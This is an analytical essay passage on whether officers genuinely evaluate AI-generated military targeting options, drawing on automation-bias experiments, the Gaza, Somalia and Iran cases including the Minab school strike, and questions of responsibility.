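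The grading in Li and colleagues' experiment carried a related risk. The three judge models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine under test, so each helped to grade its own answers. The experts' checklists reduced this risk, since a model that overlooked a hospital when planning an attack could still find it on the list when grading the plan. Li and colleagues restricted the judges to these lists because they consider language models weak at legal reasoning about what ought to happen. The experts had thus done much of the legal and ethical weighing before the test began.

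A headquarters would have no such list for a target that appeared ten minutes ago. Its lawyers could prepare only general questions, such as when someone last observed the site and who uses it at night.

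## When people approve options without evaluating them

Premise 4 was that commanders under pressure adopt unevaluated options instead of discarding them. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan describes the danger as judgement that becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Both kinds of judgement produce the same signed order, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

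### Signs of real evaluation

A very short review can show that an officer did not evaluate an option. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, cannot have watched two minutes of drone video. A long review is much weaker evidence that the officer did evaluate the option, because the officer may have spent most of that time on something else. Computer logs can show whether the officer opened the video at all.

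Rejection rates are easy to misread. If five options in every hundred are unlawful, an officer who rejects those five has the same rejection rate as one who rejects five at random, though the second officer will catch, on average, only one unlawful option in every four hundred reviewed. The share of bad options that an officer rejects would be a better measure, but someone has to know which options were bad to calculate it.

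The best sign that an officer evaluated an option is probably that they can explain the decision afterwards. But people can invent reasons or repeat the software's summary, so it helps to ask about things the summary left out. For example, an officer who approved a strike on a fuel depot should know if the software's image of the depot was nine days old.

A study of code review shows why no single sign is enough to tell whether people are evaluating what they approve. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects, over seven months and 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 28 percent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. The typical time between the code's arrival and the review rose from 3.9 hours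 to 13.5, probably because the code was waiting in a queue, but a manager who looked only at that figure might think the reviewers had become more careful.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to approving. The code changes stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the study did not directly measure the quality of the AI's code, and if the code improved, more approvals would be reasonable. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers have less to write when they approve something than when they ask for changes.

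### Automation bias at West Point

Critics of military AI most often attribute unexamined approval to automation bias, which is excessive deference to the machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy for this bias and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or under and had some university education.

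Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct, and also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

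In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets did this 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task.

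The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a "thoroughly tested" adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the two kinds of adviser differed only in their description, since both were designed to be wrong equally often. Trusting a system more because it is described as tested is sensible if the description is true, but it could mislead cadets if a supplier has exaggerated the testing.

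It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent of answers right and the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets still did better after the adjustment for practice scores. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. But by 2025 many more people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which could have made them warier of the advice.

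The public's answers came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If individuals follow the same path as they learn, a short introductory course could make some officers trust the software too much. But the study compared different people at one time, so it does not show how training changes anyone's trust in AI.

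### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report this in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, far more often than automation bias.

Those figures are probably too high. The AI should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258. If the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, as they were in practice, they would have disagreed with correct advice only about 60 times, but the published count of rejections is 229. That count would make sense if it included trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

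Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing.

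More detailed information removed the difference between the two sources. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But greater willingness to approve the software's strikes is an improvement only if those strikes deserve approval. Comparing two sources also cannot show how often people would catch a bad recommendation. An officer who refuses a strike because a computer proposed it has not evaluated it either, although refusing is safer for the villagers in the short term.

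*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a smaller Australian experiment in which trainee officers largely ignored labels like those that object-recognition software produces. Each of the 81 trainees watched twelve short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to fire a remotely controlled gun. Some of the films carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

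Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of films, trainees made the right decision much less often when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels did not reliably help them there, although following those labels could have saved an innocent person. However, with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong.

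The project's longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. A commander in a distant headquarters may see only what the software displays.

Distrust is also common outside the armed forces. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with AI, cites a 2025 review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much. In the study's own tests, people missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where it could have.

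### Anchoring and the ten-second countdown

A reviewer can reject the machine's answer and still settle on one too close to it. Dorsey warned of this anchoring with casualty estimates.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in medicine with and without time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

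| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements that became wrong after bad AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Change in the final estimate when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The AI reduced the average error both with and without time pressure. People under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they gave the AI's figure more weight and ended up further from the truth when it misled them. The difference in the size of those errors could be partly chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition. Studies in other fields have found mixed effects of time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues cite some in which people relied on automation less when they were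 hurried.

Moving towards the AI's figure can be reasonable. If two advisers are about equally reliable and make unrelated errors, it makes sense to settle halfway between them. But participants still moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though less far. They had also worked out their own answers two weeks earlier. A commander who receives a finished casualty estimate usually has no earlier figure to compare it with, so the AI's figure could anchor their judgement more strongly.

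### Options that never appear

An officer may carefully evaluate every option on the screen and still miss the best one because the software left it out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which some options "never appear at all", from automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

Suppose the software lists four ways to bomb the depot, and the officer correctly picks the least harmful. If the list leaves out waiting until the villagers have gone home, or destroying the supply bridge instead, the officer may never think of either. A log would still show that the officer opened every file, and the officer could still give good reasons for choosing that plan over the other three. Human staffs also leave out options, as when they draft one serious plan and two throwaways, but a colleague usually knows what they left out. War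 on the Rocks blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, and doubts that better software alone would fix the problem.

### Fear of blame

An officer who overrules the software and is wrong leaves a record of having ignored a warning, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation shares some of the blame with the system and whoever authorised its use. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by letting the machine decide, often without realising they are doing so. They did not measure this mechanism, and it had no visible effect on the trainees in their experiment.

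Fear of blame can also make officers more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful actions more than harmful failures to act, which would give officers a reason to hold fire. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) expects that leaders who lost a war after adopting a machine's recommendation could face censure or removal.

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. But the survey recorded what officers said about hypothetical systems. They may behave differently when a superior asks why a target is still unapproved, and how they behave probably depends largely on which mistakes that superior punishes.

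### Loss of skill

The mechanisms described so far can affect an officer on the first day with a new system. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff school, are concerned with what happens over years. Their *InterAgency Journal* article, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, applies Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well.

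Aristotle held that people acquire good judgment by practising it, as they become brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson reason that deferring is also a habit. A staff officer who accepts the software's plan every day gets practice at accepting plans and little at weighing them. Ethicists call this moral deskilling, and it could happen even if the software's plans were always better than the officer's own. Ringquist and Thompson want staffs to train both with the software and without it. They do not want officers to refuse it, since ignoring a useful tool would also be imprudent.

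This is a philosophical argument, and Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements of lost skill. Officers might also gain practice by questioning the software's plans, perhaps more than they got from drafting, because they would see many more plans. The argument is more worrying for the next generation, because today's commanders spent years drafting plans before they had to judge them. A captain who has only ever reviewed AI drafts may not notice that a plan for a river crossing has no reserve force, because he or she has never had to find one.

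### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military precedent predates modern AI. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a missile, killing the pilot.

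The crew that hit the Tornado faced inherent time scarcity, because a missile aimed at their radar could have killed them. But their training had already determined how they would use the minute. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an armed force teaches people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and blaming the operator's psychology would be misleading.

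In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. A general rule to trust the machine less would not have saved the airliner, though it would have helped the Tornado.

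### From laboratory to headquarters

The experiments on soldiers have found less evidence of automation bias than most of the debate would suggest. But they differ from headquarters work in ways that probably make people look more careful than they would be on the job.

One difference is how often the machine is wrong. In the aircraft task, the AI gave bad advice about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may stop looking before the 201st. A ten-round experiment cannot reproduce such a long run, so the code reviewers, whose approvals rose over months, may be a better guide to how officers would behave.

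Checking also took little effort. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide on the same screen, whereas checking the depot took a drone and a day and a half. The task also had a right answer, but the law accepts a range of answers on proportionality, so a careless approval can be hard to tell from a careful one.

No published experiment appears to have measured how well officers or military lawyers review the legality of options as the number of options rises. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in real clinics usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown does not reproduce well. Naito cites a theoretical argument that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle.

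Researchers could test premise 4 directly by giving military lawyers 10, 30 or 100 strike proposals per shift, hiding a known number of unlawful ones among them, and counting how many of those the lawyers approved. The lawyers would need to be free to leave proposals undecided, because premise 4 is about whether people under pressure approve proposals they have no time to judge or set them aside. The Israeli participants were more inclined to withhold approval when they distrusted the source. That counts against premise 4, at least for people judging a simulated strike with no commander waiting for the answer.

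## What happened in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Recent wars are a rougher test of premise 4 than an experiment would be. They are hard to interpret because AI usually arrived alongside other changes, such as a larger campaign, looser rules for strikes or a smaller staff, and any of these could lead officers to approve targets without evaluating them. Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous sources.

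### Gaza: a hundred targets a day

Israel's military has used at least two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most public knowledge of them comes from two reports by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The two most quoted figures from these reports concern different systems: a hundred targets a day for the Gospel and twenty seconds a target for Lavender.

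The Gospel figure is the better established because a named officer gave it. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that his officers used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year and that Gospel produced 100 in a day. Abraham quoted him in November 2023. By his figures, the daily rate rose 730-fold. He was describing the war of May 2021, which lasted eleven days, so the system may have produced about 1,100 targets in all, or 22 times the old yearly number.

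A hundred targets a day is not by itself too many to evaluate. At four minutes each, one officer could review them in under seven hours. If every target needed an hour and a half of staff work, as the fuel depot did, the total would be 150 hours a day. That would take fifteen officers on ten-hour shifts, plus whatever surveillance the targets required. Israel's army is presumably large enough to assign fifteen officers to the job. The Gospel's speed would explain rushed reviews only if the army assigned too few people or wanted the answers sooner.

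### Gaza: twenty seconds a name

The 20-second figure comes from Abraham's report of April 2024, which relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name and getting through dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man. The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers rely on its list.

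If this account is accurate, the checks were short as a matter of policy, because the army had evaluated the list as a whole and asked its reviewers to catch one kind of mistake. Some critics of premise 1 recommend a similar approach, judging a class of options in advance. But with an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people marked wrongly, and checking each target's sex would not have caught the men wrongly marked.

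The officer's numbers also suggest that the volume of names did not force such short checks. Fifty names at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. The officer must have had other work, but a reviewer with a free hour could have spent more than a minute on each name.

Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. A limit that high would have led to many civilian deaths even if Lavender had never marked the wrong person. People set the limit, and reviewing names more slowly would not have changed it.

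The Israeli military disputes the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Israeli military lawyers have also described human review as required. The review requirement does not directly contradict the anonymous officers, since a rule can require a review without setting how long it should last.

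Computer logs could settle much of the dispute, especially if they show how review times changed during the war. If reviews became longer once the army was attacking fewer targets a day, the pace of the campaign probably caused the short ones. If they stayed at twenty seconds, habit or trust in the software would be a better explanation. The anonymous source cited by Amoroso and colleagues described pressure to keep up with the software, which suggests that the chosen pace was the cause.

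### Somalia: before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined Somalia, one of the first places where American forces tried AI in targeting. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published the analysis on its website in November 2026. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi writes that Maven's software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. By then, the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mostly against the insurgent group Al Shabaab. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the early AI reduced it.

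The second finding is the more reliable of the two. Supporters of military AI often say that it will protect civilians, and if it had made a large difference in Somalia, there would probably be some sign of it. The increase is harder to attribute to Maven. The number of strikes the software aided is still classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after its arrival but not strikes made with and without it.

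President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in March 2017, nine months before Maven reached Baledogle, by declaring parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Looser rules can raise civilian deaths by allowing more strikes and riskier ones.

Suppose 20 strikes killed 10 civilians in the year before a new system arrived, and 60 strikes killed 24 in the year after. Deaths more than doubled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The system might have made each strike safer while helping the force carry out more of them, or it might have had no effect on either. If deaths per strike had risen instead, the looser rules could explain that too, because they let commanders approve strikes that their predecessors had to refuse.

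The choice of Somalia may have affected the result. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. If the military tried its new software where supervision was lightest, civilian harm there might have been high whatever software it used.

A fairer test would compare Somalia with a country where Washington relaxed the rules in the same way but did not send Maven. A better one would compare strikes of the same type, approved under the same rules, with and without Maven. Even then, the results would be weak evidence about AI-written plans, because in 2017 Maven mainly picked out vehicles and people in drone video, which is only the first step in generating an option.

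Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that shows how better detection can outpace evaluation. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it, in the middle of a raid and with most of the cameras pointed elsewhere. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it isn't known what the commander checked before the attack.

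### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. According to senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon used the software to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

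Accounts differ on how many of these targets the AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, the language model embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

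The two accounts may describe the same thing. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from a list maintained by US Central Command, which the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. If software moved a known base to the top of the day's target list, people could say the software had suggested it, even though analysts had chosen it years earlier.

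A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long officers had to judge each target, because many people can review targets at once and can start long before the first strike. The average review time per target depends on the total reviewer time available.

Suppose 40 officers share the work and each puts in ten hours a day. If they start three weeks before the war, they have 8,400 hours, or more than eight hours per target. If they start the day before, they have 24 minutes per target. The missiles would land at the same rate in both cases.

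There are signs that the real figure was low for at least some targets. The hundreds of locations that staff added in the weeks before the war cannot have had years of scrutiny. Bloomberg reported in September that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, and that they used Maven to build and vet lists in minutes instead of hours. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the Bloomberg report, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked.

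### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first morning. The war had already begun, and staff were calling parents to collect their children. A teacher who survived told reporters that she was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps, and that a second hit the building less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) has identified by name 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave higher figures at first, but in April a local prosecutor put the toll at 156.

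The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran, but within two weeks unnamed officials told several American newspapers and broadcasters that an early military investigation pointed to an American strike. According to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information about a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An official and another person familiar with the targeting similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

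Later reporting filled in how the error survived for so long.

- **2013.** Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- **2016.** A fence separates the two, and the school has its own entrance.
- **2018.** A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, in Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report.
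- **2019.** An analyst notes that the site seems to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but enters the remark in a tool that is not connected to the official target database.
- **After 2019.** The site comes up for review several more times, and nobody updates the database.

The last two points come from press reports that 25 Democratic senators cited in a July letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators had not seen the inquiry, so they qualified the reports with "if accurate".

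The database also had technical problems. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a system built in the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry, with an automated replacement years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, so there may have been little pressure to recheck an old naval site before Trump made the navy a main target of the war.

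Old imagery, which most reports blame, may be only part of the explanation. The New York Times reportedly found that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for about three years, and an image from the year before had shown the playground. If these dates are right, the school was visible in the targeting staff's imagery, and they either did not study it or did not notice what had changed.

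Minab also shows the risk of preparing targets in advance, which works only if someone confirms that the old information is still correct. The earlier work made the target look as if it had been checked, but either no one confirmed the information or the confirmation failed.

### Warnings and missing reviewers

The most damaging claim is that commanders knew some of the intelligence was old. CNN's unnamed sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed those alerts. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If so, Minab is a clear example of premise 4, because the commanders approved a target they could not yet judge instead of setting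 it aside.

They also had a standard way to resolve the doubt. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Albergotti's sources said that people would have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours and could have sent any anomaly for a closer comparison of satellite images. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

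Checking this one site would have been quick. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. If each check took half an hour, ten people could check all 1,000 targets in five ten-hour days. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The United States chose the date, so the shortage of time was largely self-imposed, although a long delay might have given Iran more warning.

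But ten people may have been hard to find. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary. The shortage of targeting specialists began earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

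The cuts probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much. A team of ten could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and would have had to choose those most likely to endanger civilians. The team might not have chosen the site, which was listed as a naval base, unless it compared the coordinates with maps of schools.

### People or software

Many commentators blamed AI within days of the strike. Albergotti responded in March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. According to this account, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and search public records faster than people can.

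According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September report, investigators found three failures that compounded each other: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian protection, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, overstates these findings.

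Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added checks of this kind to Maven. The change shows that the old version lacked a check some officers thought it had, though it does not prove that version was defective.

The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People let the file go out of date, as Albergotti points out. If staff then relied on Maven to catch old files, that reliance helps explain why the error got through. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, because officers could make the mistake without a false recommendation from Maven, by assuming that a file it had not flagged was current.

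Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. In one, staff waited for a warning that never came, and in the other, commanders received warnings and bypassed them. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a separate database, or if senior commanders saw them and the staff did not. But the difference affects whether the mistake lay with staff who may have trusted a tool too much or with commanders who decided to risk other people's lives.

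The sources also have interests. Officials under investigation may prefer to blame a program, and people who built or promoted Maven may prefer to blame analysts. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than those who spoke in March, which is a reason to give their account more weight. However, all of them were describing a document the public has not seen.

### The UN mission and the unpublished inquiry

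In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, which Central Command denies carrying out. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding. The White House called the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In AP's account, neither the White House nor the State Department addressed how the Minab school came to be a target.

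The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. Anzalone (2026) therefore writes in *UN Report*, an article for Antiwar.com, that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission did not find that anyone knew the building was a school, though readers could easily take Anzalone's phrase to mean that. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and described the mental element as recklessness.

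That finding is consistent with the account of an old file and ignored warnings, but does not independently prove it. The mission cited civil society organisations that thought the error was most likely caused by failures of verification, including outdated intelligence. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had already invoked the legal duty to verify targets.

The Pentagon's inquiry should contain much better evidence, since its investigators interviewed people involved in the strike. They submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In July an official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. In October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth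 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The elections have passed, and there is no sign yet that the Pentagon has released the report.

Central Command also did not order the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. Cohen's sources said that this was unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and that only a few officers could see the findings from the interviews. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Whatever the reason, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

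### What would separate the causes

Correcting the database would almost certainly have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed a known school from its list. Heeding the warnings would probably have prevented the strike too, and a properly staffed review might have. Several safeguards had to fail for the strike to happen, so it makes little sense to single out one as responsible.

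The role of AI's speed is the least certain. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, a force without Maven might have struck about 100 targets on the first day. Minab might not have been among them, although it could have been because Iran's navy was a priority. Even if reviews were as careful as before, ten times as many strikes would mean about ten times as many errors of this kind.

The inquiry's interviews and the software's logs could show which failures mattered most at Minab.

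| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Bad data | Reviewers had time to study the file and found nothing in it to doubt |
| Chosen tempo | Commanders saw the warnings, could have had the site re-verified, and went ahead to keep to the schedule |
| Thin staffing | Someone asked for a check, and nobody was free to make it |
| Reliance on Maven | Reviewers skipped a check they used to make because they expected the software to make it |

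CNN's sources support the second row and Bloomberg's the fourth, and neither group has produced documents.

The Minab strike became known because it went so badly wrong, so it is a poor guide to how commanders treated the other thousand targets. A better test of premise 4 would be how many targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and how many of those warnings led someone to look again. If 300 files carried a warning and staff re-verified 290, the school was one of ten that they did not recheck. If staff re-verified none, commanders approved 300 targets without evaluating them, even if the other 299 were exactly what the database listed.

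## Who is responsible for an option nobody had time to judge

Suppose the staff had never spent 38 hours evaluating the strike on the fuel depot. Instead, a colonel read in the software's proposal at noon that the strike would probably kill three civilians, and approved it after 20 seconds. At seven that evening, the bomb killed fifteen villagers queuing for heating oil.

To call someone responsible for these deaths can mean at least four things.

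- **Causal responsibility:** the person's actions contributed to the deaths. This is true of the colonel, the pilot and the programmers.
- **Moral blame:** the person acted badly and deserves censure or resentment.
- **Legal liability:** a court could punish the person. A state can also be liable, and may owe compensation.
- **The duty to answer:** the person must explain the decision to the villagers' families, to superiors or to the public, even if they did nothing wrong.

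A general who took over the command the next morning would have a duty to answer for the strike without having caused it. If the colonel had made every feasible check, she would still have helped cause the deaths, but she would not be to blame for them.

### What a commander needs to deserve blame

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) states that a person must know the particular facts, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) adds that people are not responsible if they were coerced or could not have foreseen the outcome. It also quotes an earlier argument that anyone who authorises lethal force needs "sufficient time to be deliberative".

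The colonel can be blamed for approving the strike because she knew she had not checked. She seems to have an excuse under these conditions, since she did not know about the queue and could not have discovered it in 20 seconds. But a driver who shuts her eyes at a crossing doesn't see the pedestrian, and we still blame her for shutting her eyes. The colonel could also have refused the strike, which takes no longer than approving it, and the depot would still have been there the next day. She would have had a much better excuse if a missile had been on its way.

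An article on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, describes a harder case. At 2:47 a.m. an officer receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's analysts have watched the target for sixteen hours, but the officer has never met them. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for legal advice. No procedure covers the situation, so the officer improvises some questions and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the officer thinks about the decision for six months.

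This officer is in a better position than the colonel, because other people have done much of the evaluation. Whether the officer would deserve blame for a mistake depends on how reasonable it was to rely on those people. The article ends with the reminder "You can say no," but an officer whose superiors punish refusals has less freedom than that suggests.

### Blaming the person who approved

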